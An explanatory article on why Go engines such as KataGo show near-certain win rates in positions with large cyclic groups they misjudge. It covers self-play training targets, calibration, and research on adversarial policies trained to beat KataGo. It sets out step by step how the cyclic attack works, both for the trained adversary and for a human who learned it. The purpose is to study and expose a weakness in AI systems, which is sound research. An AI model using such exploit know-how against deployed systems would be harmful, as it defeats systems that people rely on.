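# Why a strong game AI can be confident in positions it misjudges: win-rate estimates and large vulnerable groups in Go

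## How a Go program arrives at a win rate

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to control more of it than the other. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and the best programs are now far stronger than any human. These programs also show a win rate, which is the estimated probability that one side will win from the current position. Players study their own games by looking for the moves where it drops. The estimate is usually good, but it fails badly in one class of positions. In these, a large group of the program's own stones is about to die and the game is lost, but the program still estimates its chance of winning at 99%. Most of the research on this failure concerns KataGo, an open-source program by the American programmer David Wu.

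### Capture, eyes and races

Players place stones on the intersections of the lines, called points. A full-size board has 19 lines each way, so 361 points. Black moves first. Stones never move once placed, and they leave the board only when captured. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) sets out the rules, most of which follow from this. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a chain's last liberty, the whole chain is removed, whatever its size. A player may not make a move that leaves the new stone without liberties, unless that move captures something.

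That last rule can make a group safe from capture. An eye is an empty space inside a group. If Black has completely surrounded a white group that has only one eye, a single point, Black can play there because the stone fills White's last liberty and captures the group. If the group has two separate eyes, Black can't play in either, because the stone would have no liberties and would capture nothing while White still has the other eye. The group then stays alive unless White fills an eye by mistake.

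A "group" here means one or more nearby chains of one colour that live or die together, even if the chains do not touch. A group is dead when its owner can no longer save it, though its stones may stay on the board until the end of the game. It is unsettled when whether it lives or dies depends on who plays next.

A group without two eyes, or room to make them, needs another way to survive. It can run out and connect to living stones. It can settle into a seki, a standoff in which whoever attacks first loses their own stones, so both groups stay on the board. Or it can win a capturing race, in which two groups without two eyes are fighting and each player tries to fill the other's liberties first. In the simplest race, where the groups have no eyes and share no liberties, the player to move wins if their group has at least as many liberties as the opponent's. With five liberties each, the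 player to move captures first, but with five against the opponent's six, they lose by one turn.

Real races are harder to count, and Wu lists several reasons in Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The two groups may share liberties, and the attacker may need an extra preparatory move to fill some of them. Eyes of different sizes are worth different numbers of liberties, and three or four groups may be racing at once. There can also be a ko, where the players could capture one stone back and forth forever if the rules didn't forbid repeating the position. The player who has just lost the stone must therefore make a threat elsewhere before recapturing, so a fight in one corner comes to depend on the threats left in another.

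### Why one large group can decide the game

The game ends when both players pass. Under area scoring, which the Chinese rules use, the players remove dead stones, and each player gets one point for every stone they have left on the board and every empty point their stones surround. White also gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, to compensate for moving second.

A captured stone therefore counts twice, because its owner loses the point and the opponent normally gains it. Losing a ten-stone chain moves the margin by about 20 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values a two-stone handicap, in which the weaker player starts with two stones on the board, at roughly 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) puts the same handicap at 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning at the start. Losing ten stones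 is enough to wipe out a 99% lead, and a large group can have several times that many. The loss is often larger still, because any enemy stones that the group had trapped, and that its owner was counting as dead, come back to life when the group is captured.

A large group is less safe than it might seem. A long chain usually has many liberties and plenty of room for eyes, which is generally enough in ordinary play. But the opponent can fill the liberties one by one, and if the group never gets a second eye, the safety of thirty or forty stones depends on an escape route or on the exact liberty count in a capturing race.

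The groups at the centre of the research also form a large closed loop, usually around enemy stones, and are called cyclic groups. A small example is a single chain of sixteen white stones on the border of a five-by-five square of points in the middle of the board. In the three-by-three space inside this ring, eight black stones surround an empty centre point. Outside, twenty points touch the ring. Living black stones occupy nineteen of them, and the twentieth is empty.

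The white ring and the eight black stones inside it now have one liberty each. The ring's liberty is the empty point outside, and the black stones' liberty is the centre. If it is Black's turn, Black plays outside and captures the ring's sixteen stones. If it is White's turn, White plays in the centre and captures the eight black stones, which increases the ring's liberties from one to nine. The 25 points of the square go to whoever moves first, so the turn is worth about 50 points. A beginner can get this right by counting liberties. In real games the loop is usually larger and less regular, with more liberties on both sides and perhaps a ko, but the problem is similar.

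### From the board to a number

KataGo begins with a neural network rather than this kind of liberty counting. The network is a long series of numerical operations whose weights are learned in training. Its input is the position, recent moves, the rules, the komi and a few hand-made features, such as a map of the stones that a simple chase would capture. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes the outputs, three of which matter here.

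- The **policy** is a probability for each possible next move, high for moves that look worth playing.
- The **value estimate** is the probability that the side in question wins. For the network this means winning a game in which KataGo plays both sides, a condition that matters later.
- The **ownership prediction** is a forecast, point by point, of who will hold the board at the end. KataGo's analysis output gives it on a scale from −1 to 1. If the points under a group come out firmly in its owner's colour, the network is treating that group as alive.

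The raw estimate is the network's value estimate before any search. A program can play well from the network alone by taking the move with the highest policy probability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) rated the strongest KataGo network of the time, without search, as comparable to a top-100 European player.

Monte Carlo tree search, a way of reading ahead selectively, makes the program stronger than any human. The search builds a tree of positions with the current one at its root. Each step, called a visit, starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each position, a formula favours moves with good results so far and moves with a high policy but few visits. On the opponent's turns, the program picks moves that are good for the opponent. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position and runs the network on it. It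 then includes the new value estimate in the running average of every position along the path. After a few hundred or a few thousand visits, the program generally plays the most-visited move. Wang and colleagues estimated that the KataGo of that time was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

The average at the root is the searched estimate, which is the number a user normally sees. KataGo's documentation lists it as "winrate" and the network's own estimate as "rawWinrate". In the documentation's sample analysis of an early position, with 500 visits, the policy gave 89% to the move Q5, which received 495 of the visits. Three other moves shared four visits. The win rate was 86.7% for both Q5 and the position as a whole, because nearly all the visits in the average went to Q5.

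The policy strongly influences which moves the search examines. Every win-rate estimate in the average comes from the same network, except where a line of play reaches the end of the game and the program can count the score. Reading ahead helps because positions a few moves later are often easier to judge. If they are just as hard for the network, averaging many of its estimates does not help much.

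### Where the network's judgement comes from

KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play), starting from random moves and using no human games. In each training game, the search chooses the moves for both sides. Training then shifts the network's policy towards the moves the search preferred, its value estimate towards the actual winner, and its ownership prediction towards the final state of the board. Wu added the ownership prediction because a win or loss carries little information. If the network misjudges one corner, it cannot learn from the result alone that the mistake was there, but the ownership error is located in that corner. The improved network strengthens the search, which produces better games for further training. The first full run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers have kept a successor run going since November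 2020, and KataGo's training site now lists more than 106 million games.

### A superhuman player

The method has worked well by ordinary measures. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) describes KataGo as the strongest open-source Go program and a very widely used study tool among amateurs and professionals. National team members train with it and television commentators consult it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour in every game. Before the match he said that beating an AI on even terms was currently impossible, and afterwards he told The Korea Times that he could not be confident of winning consistently even with the two stones. Eight days after the last game, the KataGo project released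 its first transformer networks, which use the architecture behind large language models and are stronger than all its earlier networks.

In the first game of that match, Shin's win probability briefly passed 99% before he made a serious mistake in the lower right corner, International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports. He resigned after 245 moves. The estimate may still have been correct, since even very good human players sometimes lose games they were winning.

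That explanation does not cover the cyclic groups. Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. In their games, KataGo's estimated win rate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, even when its cyclic group was already in danger. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the opponent captured the group, when it was too late to save it. The program that beat KataGo this way loses to human amateurs. These results raise the question of how a program stronger than any human can be almost certain of winning a position it has already lost.

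## What the win rate predicts, and how it can be right on average and wrong locally

KataGo can be confident in positions it misjudges partly because its network learns to predict the results of self-play games. Nobody knows the correct verdict on most positions, so training uses those results instead.

### The training target

Take a position from a self-play game and let z stand for the result: z = 1 if the player to move went on to win, and z = 0 if that player lost. The network outputs a probability of winning, p. KataGo's training, as Wu sets it out, compares the two with cross-entropy, a standard penalty for probability forecasts:

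penalty = −z ln p − (1 − z) ln(1 − p)

Only one of the two terms counts in each game. If the player won, the penalty is −ln p, which is 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for a forecast of 99%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty.

Suppose the network cannot tell 100 positions apart, so it must give them all the same p, and the player to move won 80 of the games. The average penalty is then −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p), which is 0.526 nats at p = 0.7, 0.500 at p = 0.8 and 0.545 at p = 0.9. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p), so the minimum is at exactly p = 0.8. The same calculation works for any share of wins, so the best output is the average result among the positions that the network cannot tell apart.

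Which boards the network treats as similar depends on the differences it has learned to detect. Two boards may differ by only one liberty of a large group, which is enough to decide a capturing race. If the network doesn't detect that difference, it gives both boards the average of the two outcomes, because that single number minimizes the penalty.

The results are noisy. In KataGo's first full run, only a quarter of the turns in training games got a full search, of 600 positions at first and 1,000 later, while the rest got 100 and later 200. Wu chose this because training the value estimate takes many games, since each game supplies only one independent result. The run produced about 241 million training positions from 4.2 million games, so roughly 57 positions shared each result z. If one side lost a won game through a mistake at move 200, every earlier training position from that game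 was labeled a loss for that side.

The average is also weighted. According to KataGo's notes on its methods, a change made in 2020 gives extra weight to positions where the search's choice of moves differed greatly from the policy's prediction, so those positions can enter the training data several times. The notes also say that KataGo plays training games to the end, with faster searches once the result looks settled, whereas some earlier programs resigned. Resignation lets the program's own estimate decide the result, so a side wrongly estimated at 99% would get the win without the game being played out.

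### A forecast about equal players

A win rate therefore depends on the players as well as the position. Wu, posting as lightvector, explained this in the January 2020 forum thread *KataGo new run*. Normally, both sides look for positions that would be favourable "if the rest of the game were played by equal players". Wu was announcing a training run that partly dropped this condition. In a small share of its games, one side searched more than the other but started at a disadvantage, and an extra input indicated which side the network was playing. The side with less search still tried its best and learned to play solidly, while the side with more search learned to make the game messy.

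A network trained this way gives different win rates for the same stones, depending on that input. Users can set the input, and KataGo's documentation describes a parameter that makes the network assume one side has up to eight times as much search as the other, instead of assuming equal strength. In July 2024 the project also released a network that was trained on human games and estimates the win rate for players of a chosen rank. So one position can have different win rates for two equal copies of KataGo, for a strong copy against a weak one, and for two club players, and all three can be correct.

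The documentation makes a similar distinction for the score. The "lead" is the number of points that would have to be deducted from one side's score to make the game even. The "self-play score" is the average final margin when KataGo plays the game out against itself. In the documentation's sample position, the lead is 8.2 points and the self-play score is 10.5. The documentation recommends using the lead because KataGo does not purely maximise its score, which can bias the self-play average.

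### What an error in a win rate would be

A win-rate estimate of 80% already fully expresses the program's uncertainty about who will win. People who review their games with these programs often want a margin of error as well, but "plus or minus 5%" would add nothing. With a half-point in the komi and a ban on repeating positions, every game has a winner. Each position is therefore already won or lost under perfect play, and the correct figure is always 100% or 0%. An estimate of 80% is 20 points too low if the position is won and 80 points too high if it is lost. If the estimates are sound, four in five positions rated 80% are won and one in five is lost.

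An error needs something to compare the estimate with, and there are several candidates.

A win rate can be checked against perfect play, a longer search, or the results of games between humans. *Analyzing KataGo*, a thesis supervised by Martin Müller, matched KataGo against an exact solver, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches. If the estimate for a move shifts by two points when the search grows from 700 visits to 12,000, the shorter search was probably off by at least that much. Engine win rates fit human games badly, but this is easy to correct by plotting the engine's percentages for positions from those games against the results, fitting a curve, and showing users the value on the curve.

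Errors in two estimates can also cancel. If two candidate moves lead to nearly the same continuation, misjudging it affects both estimates, so the comparison between the moves may be good even though both numbers are wrong. In the 2018 forum thread *On the accuracy of winrates*, moha suggested that playing strength depends on this kind of comparison. A move rated 75% may not win three games in four, but it should still be better than one rated 70%. This helps explain how a program can play superbly with a badly wrong estimate. If it counts a doomed group as alive in every line it considers, the mistake inflates all its options about equally, so it still chooses well elsewhere on the board.

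### Calibration and local accuracy

For a forecaster that plays against itself, the natural comparison is with the results of self-play. Draw positions at random from self-play games. The estimates are calibrated if, for every value q,

P(z = 1 | p = q) = q

If win-rate estimates are right on average, a player wins a fraction q of all positions where their estimate is q. Vance, another poster in moha's thread, suggested testing this by finding 1,000 positions where the estimate for Black is 60%, letting the program play them out, and counting the wins. If Black wins 600 games, the estimates are good. If Black wins 800, they are useful but too cautious, and if White wins 600, something is wrong. moha pointed out that the test doesn't require new games if someone has stored the estimates from past games, because those can be compared with the results.

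Passing such a test is less of an achievement than it sounds. If Black and White win equally often, a program that answers 50% in every position is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing about Go. The definition pools all positions with the same estimate, whatever they look like. To be accurate on a particular class of positions C, such as those with a large cyclic group, the estimates have to meet a stricter condition:

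P(z = 1 | p = q, position in C) = q

The overall frequency is an average of the frequencies in the classes, weighted by how common each class is, so a rare class hardly affects it. Underestimates in one class can also offset overestimates in another.

If KataGo won only 95% of all the positions it rated at 99%, the network could correct this average error by lowering its outputs in that range, without learning anything new about the game. To correct a local error, it has to learn what distinguishes the misjudged positions from the others. Its win rates can therefore be well calibrated overall and still be very wrong in some positions.

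Even overall calibration carries over only loosely to the win rate that users see. The penalty applies to the raw estimate, but users see the searched estimate, which is an average over a tree of positions selected by the search's own criteria. According to KataGo's documentation, the mechanics of the search have a related effect on the score, making the reported spread of final scores much too wide.

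### One position in a thousand

An invented example shows how much a calibration chart can miss. Take all the positions that the program rates at 99%. In 999 out of 1,000 the estimate is right, and the side in question wins 99% of the time. In the remaining one the program has misjudged a large group, and the same side wins only 5% of the time. The observed frequency is

0.999 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.98906

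or 98.9%. On a chart of estimates against results, the point for 99% sits a tenth of a percentage point too low.

Only a large test would detect this. In 10,000 games from such positions, a calibrated program would lose about 100. This one loses about 109, of which nine or ten come from the misjudged positions. The number of losses varies by about ten between such tests through chance alone, so the excess is too small to distinguish from chance. With around 45,000 independent games, it would reach two standard errors. Even then, the tester could restore perfect calibration by relabelling every 99% as 98.9%, which would leave the program as wrong as before about the large group.

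The penalty does react strongly to each misjudged position. With an estimate of 99% and a true rate of 5%, the average penalty is −0.05 ln 0.99 − 0.95 ln 0.01, or about 4.38 nats. With the correct estimate of 5% it would be 0.20. Correcting the estimate therefore saves about 4.2 nats per position, which is a lot when a pure guess at 50% costs only 0.69. But training minimises the average over all the data, so it multiplies the saving by the frequency of the class:

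| Share of misjudged positions among those rated 99% | Observed win frequency | Saving from correcting them, per position rated 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.9% | 0.0042 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 98.1% | 0.042 nats |
| 1 in 10 | 89.6% | 0.42 nats |
| All | 5% | 4.2 nats |

If one in 1,000 positions rated 99% is misjudged, training gives the network only a small incentive to correct them. Positions rated 99% have an average training loss of about 0.06 nats, roughly three quarters of it from ordinary upsets, and the correction would remove about 7% of the total. The network's capacity could also be used to reduce other errors. Rating an even position at 60% adds only 0.02 nats, about 1/200 as much as a misjudged position adds. If such positions are 200 times as common, correcting them reduces the average loss just as much, and it may be far easier. One in 1,000 is also a high estimate for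 positions that self-play seldom produces. At one in a million, correcting the misjudged positions would reduce the average loss by about four millionths of a nat.

Ordinary losses also dilute the evidence of the error. Out of 1,000 positions rated 99%, the program loses about eleven, and ten of those losses are upsets in correctly rated positions. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the eleventh, which comes from a misjudged position. KataGo's ownership prediction helps to locate the error, but Wu's formula spreads the ownership penalty over the whole board. If the network is as confident and as wrong about 60 of the 361 points as it is about the win rate, those points together add about a sixth as much to the training penalty as the win rate does. The rarity of such positions reduces that contribution too.

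The bottom row of the table matters once an opponent can choose the positions, because a calibration figure holds only for the mix of positions it was measured on. An opponent who knows how to create the misjudged kind, as in a cyclic attack, can steer the program from positions like those in the top row to positions like those in the bottom row, where it still shows a 99% win rate but has only a 5% chance of winning.

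### Shin Jin-seo's 99%

A 99% estimate can also fail without any misjudgement of the board. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that the broadcast displays for Shin's match against KataGo started him at 99% because of his two-stone lead of about 18.5 points. He then lost the first game. According to Son, a reporter for Korea JoongAng Daily, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach in the upper right that made a month of preparation useless. KataGo first led on the display at Black's 103rd move, when Shin tried to split White's groups in the centre and on the lower side. KataGo then captured five stones in the lower right corner, and its lead on the display was 28.8 points when Shin resigned.

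Shin's win rate dipped to 89% at one stage of the second game, which he won by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points. The Korea Times reports that his win rate never fell below 95% in that game, while Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* reports that it stayed at 99% to the end.

The opening 99% is a forecast for engine-strength play on both sides. It is sensible for two copies of KataGo when one starts 18.5 points ahead, but in these games Shin was playing one side. KataGo ran on four graphics cards and had up to 20 seconds per move, enough to examine 26,000 variations, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Shin had five hours for the game. Each side makes about 120 moves in a long game, so a player who gives up about 0.15 points more per move than the opponent loses the whole 18.5. Shin lost ground in all three games, although some of it was deliberate. Segye Ilbo's commentator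 noted that in the third game he accepted a small loss in the upper right to keep the position simple. This is much like the solid style that KataGo's networks learn for the side with less search.

Practice games are better evidence that the 99% did not apply to humans. Kim (2026), in *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리*, writes that KataGo had reportedly won practically all of its practice games against professionals while giving them two stones, and that some professionals had lost even with four. If the 99% had been a forecast for those games, the professionals should have won nearly all of them.

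Shin's record was similar at first. Until the organisers offered him the match, he had never won a two-stone game against a program of about KataGo's strength, and had never lost one with three stones. He told reporters that his chances were below 10% if the game turned into a fight, and 60–70% or better if it came down to the late stages, according to Ryu (2026), in *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 “2승 이상 거두고 싶다*. He won more often after he began to prepare seriously, Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* reports. Shin had become better at this particular task, but the two stones were worth as much as before, and the engine's figure for them would not have changed.

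The match is weak evidence about any of these numbers. If Shin's true chance had been 99% in each game, he would have won two games and lost one about 3% of the time, which counts somewhat against the figure. But that score has a probability of 38% whether his true chance was 80% or 50%, so three games can't distinguish between those two chances. They test calibration even less, because calibration concerns many different positions with the same estimate, and these games all began from the same two-stone advantage.

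One way to tell a mismatch of players from a misjudged board is to change the players. A copy of KataGo in Shin's seat, with the same two stones, should win about as often as the display predicted. But changing the players doesn't help when a large ring of stones has one liberty left and the opponent is to move, because the opponent captures the ring on the next move even if KataGo takes over at full strength with any amount of search.

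z is the result of a self-play game, in which the opponent is also KataGo. If that copy also rates the ring as safe, it may never play the capturing moves, and the side that should have lost goes on to win. The 99% then correctly forecasts the self-play game even though it misjudges the position. In the invented example, self-play found the capture in nearly every game, so the results pointed towards the right answer. If both copies nearly always miss the capture, z is a win in nearly every game, and lowering the estimate to 5% would increase the penalty.

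## A won game until the last move: the failure measured

Evidence of an error that both copies share has to come from games against other opponents. One early public case was on 13 March 2016, when AlphaGo was leading Lee Sedol by three games to none and Lee played an unexpected move, the 78th of the fourth game. Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, wrote on Twitter that the program's reply at move 79 was a mistake. NPR's *after three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports that the output of AlphaGo's value network was still around 70% at move 79 and "dived on move 87". The drop came four AlphaGo turns after the mistake, and AlphaGo later resigned.

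Lee's move 78 may not have been sound. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, reviewed the game afterwards and became convinced that the move "didn't actually work", according to *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016). It nevertheless led AlphaGo to make a fatal mistake, and DeepMind's team was still trying to understand why at the time. If Redmond was right, the 70% estimate was not too high when Lee played, but became too high after AlphaGo's reply.

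A single game doesn't show how common such errors are, and a win-rate estimate of 70% still implies a 30% chance of losing. To measure the failure, researchers needed a way to produce it on demand.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues found one, in work first posted in 2022 and revised in 2023. Their victim was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time, and they froze its weights. The adversary was a second network that started from random weights and played all its training games against the victim. Its training otherwise resembled KataGo's, but it learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn, because the victim's turns would have taught it to play like the victim. The researchers could run the victim's network on any position, as anyone can with an open-source program, but the attack didn't use the weights. During a game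 the adversary could only place stones or pass.

The main change was in the search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will pick good moves. Take an invented example: the adversary is considering a trap that only one reply defuses, and the victim's policy gives that reply a probability of 2%. An ordinary search concentrates its visits on the defusing reply, so the trap looks worthless. The adversary's search draws each reply at random from the victim's own policy instead. About 98 visits in 100 then pass through replies that miss the trap. If the trap wins whenever the victim misses it, the average is

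0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

and the adversary goes ahead. Against a victim that plays straight from its network, this is an exact model of the opponent. It underestimates a victim that searches.

A random network is hard to improve by playing a strong one, because it loses nearly every game. The adversary therefore began against an early, weak KataGo network and moved through eleven networks from KataGo's public archive, advancing whenever it was winning more than half its games. After the last network, the researchers raised the victim's search in steps from 2 visits per move to 131,072, waiting for a 75% win rate before each step. They had also patched the victims to stop them from passing too early, because an earlier adversary had won by exploiting that. The patch hardly affected KataGo's strength.

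Training the adversary took about a million games and 2,223 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of work by an Nvidia V100 processor. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the victim, KataGo, had taken at least 56.6 million games and 15,881 GPU-days. The adversary needed less than 2% as many games but about 14% as much compute, because KataGo's long searches made games late in training take more compute. The adversary's network was also very small, and evaluating a position with it takes about 1/48 of the computation that KataGo's network needs.

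Using 600 visits per move, the finished adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched victim playing without search. If its true win rate were below 99.7%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of winning them all. It also won all 1,000 games against the unpatched network, so the patch did not create the weakness. Search helps the victim somewhat, but the adversary still won 95.7% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits per move, a superhuman setting.

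The adversary wins and loses by huge margins. *Cyclic attack*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team work, shows six games the adversary won against the network without search, by 106.5 to 137.5 points, and two games it lost to the victim with 4,096 visits, by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it either captures a very large group or finishes with almost nothing.

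### One game, move by move

FAR AI's *Game analysis* follows a game between a slightly earlier version of the adversary, playing White, and KataGo at 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opens poorly, and by move 9 KataGo's estimate of Black's win rate is above 90%. A strong human playing Black would also have a large advantage in this position.

At move 20 White starts a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape that players normally consider dead. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to Black. Kellin Pelrine, the team's expert player, analysed the game and suspects that this helps White later. KataGo often leaves White's moves unanswered where Black is already strong.

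From move 74 White brings the supposedly dead stones back into play. Over the next hundred moves or so, it slowly and openly surrounds Black's stones in the top left, which have formed a closed loop. At move 189 Black can still save the loop with a simple move and win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks even someone who has played for only a few months might find that move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after that the loop cannot escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points.

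The adversary began using loops only partway through its training. Pelrine's team sampled games from the whole of that training and found no consistent plan in the early ones, only KataGo networks that miscounted liberties in various positions. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary began getting KataGo to build a huge group with few liberties, surrounded by ko fights and single stones that KataGo could have captured at once. KataGo often lost the group when it filled one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected, and the adversary captured everything on the next move. Only some of these groups were loops. The attack won consistently against the network alone but almost never when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary relied mostly on loops, and towards the end of training, at 545 million, it was setting traps that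 took more moves to close.

Loops are therefore the most effective way to exploit a somewhat wider weakness with large groups. They also need space. The adversary trained on boards of many sizes, but it builds loops and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

### What the win rate did

Wang and colleagues noted that KataGo's win-rate estimate usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture. They also scored the estimates against the results, using the same cross-entropy penalty as in training. They averaged the penalty at each turn over the games that KataGo, at 4,096 visits, lost to the adversary, and compared it with the average for self-play games. The penalty stayed well above the self-play level for most of the game and came close to it only 40 to 50 moves from the end. This is consistent with a reversal just before the capture, because these games often continue for dozens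 of moves afterwards.

Scoring only lost games makes any forecaster look bad, because even a sound estimate of 99% incurs a heavy penalty in the one game out of a hundred that is lost. But the selection makes little difference here, since the adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against this victim. If KataGo's estimate had been exactly 99% at some point in every game, the average penalty at those points would have been about 4.5 nats, compared with 0.69 for a 50% estimate.

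For most of that time, however, 99% was a reasonable estimate of the position. In the game above, Black was winning until move 189, and a strong human taking over Black's stones would probably have won. The estimate was a poor forecast of this game because KataGo was about to miss the saving move, but it misjudged the position itself only after the last chance to save the loop had gone. Wang and colleagues measured how long this misjudgement lasted in 25 games that KataGo lost at 1,600 visits, and it averaged 6.4 moves, about three turns for each player. The high penalty over a hundred moves or more therefore mostly reflects KataGo's later failure to save the loop, and the period in which it misjudges a lost position is usually much shorter.

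Even when KataGo won, it showed little sign of having detected the danger. In all ten wins that Pelrine's team examined, the adversary had set up a loop or a loop with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the loop immediately or on its next turn but played elsewhere, in some cases because its search wrongly predicted that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, but usually with moves that would also be natural for a player tidying up a won game.

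In some games the estimate changed direction several times. The Game analysis page gives these figures for KataGo, playing White at 4,096 visits, in a game that Wang and colleagues picked at random:

| Move | KataGo's estimated win rate |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | below 1% |
| 254 | above 99% |
| 266 | below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | below 1% |

The adversary captured the group at move 273, and the estimate stayed below 1% until the end of the game, 74 moves later.

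A sound forecaster could hardly ever produce such a sequence. Suppose its estimate always equals the true chance of winning, given everything it has seen so far. It now stands at 99%, and h is the probability that it will later fall to 1%. The present estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones, which cannot exceed 100%, so

0.99 ≤ h × 0.01 + (1 − h) × 1

and h is at most about 1%. The same limit applies to a rise from 1% to 99%. For the first fall, from 91%, the limit is about 9%. Multiplying the limits for all five reversals gives roughly one in a billion. Some of the reversals may have been real, because a ko fight was going on and the adversary makes mistakes too. But a sound estimate would have allowed for those possibilities in advance, and would not have stood at 99% or 1% while they were open.

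The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. Its network had learned from the results of games against KataGo, so its estimates depend partly on how often KataGo fails to defend. KataGo's estimates are based on play against an opponent like itself. Slow changes are what one would expect from a network trained on many such positions, though they do not prove that the adversary's estimates were accurate.

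### A specific weakness

The program that beats KataGo every time is otherwise a weak Go player. Tony Wang, the first author and a Go novice, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. The team also let the public play it for a month on the KGS server. After more than 2,300 games, the server ranked it at around 17 kyu. Kyu ranks are for learners and count down from about 30 to 1, so 17 kyu is a novice's rank. GNU Go, a free program that predates neural-network Go, ranks higher on the same server, at 10 to 11 kyu.

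The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. However, the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves when it played humans, which must have weakened it somewhat. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponent would have changed much, since the attack already works poorly against some other KataGo networks.

One of these is a very early KataGo network, far weaker than the final victim. When the adversary was at the stage of attacking large groups with few liberties, it began to win consistently against later networks but did worse against this early one. When far ahead, the early network made many defensive moves. Most were unnecessary, but some happened to save the large group. Pelrine's team doesn't think it judged the positions any better. Human beginners also make such moves when they can't tell whether a group needs defending.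 A stronger network wastes fewer moves, so it has less protection against a danger it doesn't detect.

Deeper reading doesn't explain the wins either. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. Strange play isn't enough to win either. Wang and colleagues wrote four simple programs that played random moves, random moves near the edge, a spiral from the edge inwards, or a mirror image of KataGo's last move. None did well against the patched victim, even when the victim played without search, though the mirror program won very occasionally.

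### People using the attack

A trained adversary might depend on exact arrangements of stones that only a computer could find, as some attacks on image classifiers depend on exact pixel values. Pelrine tested this by studying the adversary's games and then playing the attack without a computer's help. On KGS he played JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot on the server at the time. He won 14 games out of 15. He also captured the loop in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. With only 15 games, his true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%, but even top professionals normally can't beat such programs.

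The attacker first builds a small inside group and gets the program to surround it, then surrounds the resulting loop from outside, and finally makes its capture certain before the program defends. The attacker also needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. In a game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, Pelrine had the inside group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had created a position where Black's best move was to fill the gap in the loop. He had the loop surrounded by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

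Pelrine called the plan "not completely trivial" but not "super-difficult" to learn, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*. He played in the corners as a distraction, and KataGo didn't respond to the threat even when the encirclement was almost complete.

In one of the games against JBXKata005, the period of plain misjudgement lasted much longer than six moves. At move 189 the bot's loop still had several liberties but could no longer avoid capture. The bot played on until its opponent captured the loop, and resigned at move 237.

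Pelrine then gave the same bot three, five and nine handicap stones, and won each time. With nine stones, a top professional would be practically certain to beat any opponent, human or computer. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many holes at move 141, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured some of the surrounding stones. It did neither and resigned at move 227. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, received two stones, and The Korea Times reports that some analysts had thought he might need as many as six. A capture that swings the score by more than 100 points can make up for a nine-stone handicap, which ordinary skill could not do against a program this strong.

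Wu has confirmed the weakness, and other players have since beaten several programs with the attack. Pelrine also beat a KataGo network from December 2023 that had trained on such positions, though it was playing without search, in a game on FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*. According to the Chinese site Ifeng, Ke Jie, who won eight world titles and lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the top programs by playing dumb, even after giving them nine handicap stones. He said this exploits a bug and isn't real strength. The failure of the random-move programs suggests that playing dumb works only as part of an encirclement.

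### Other programs

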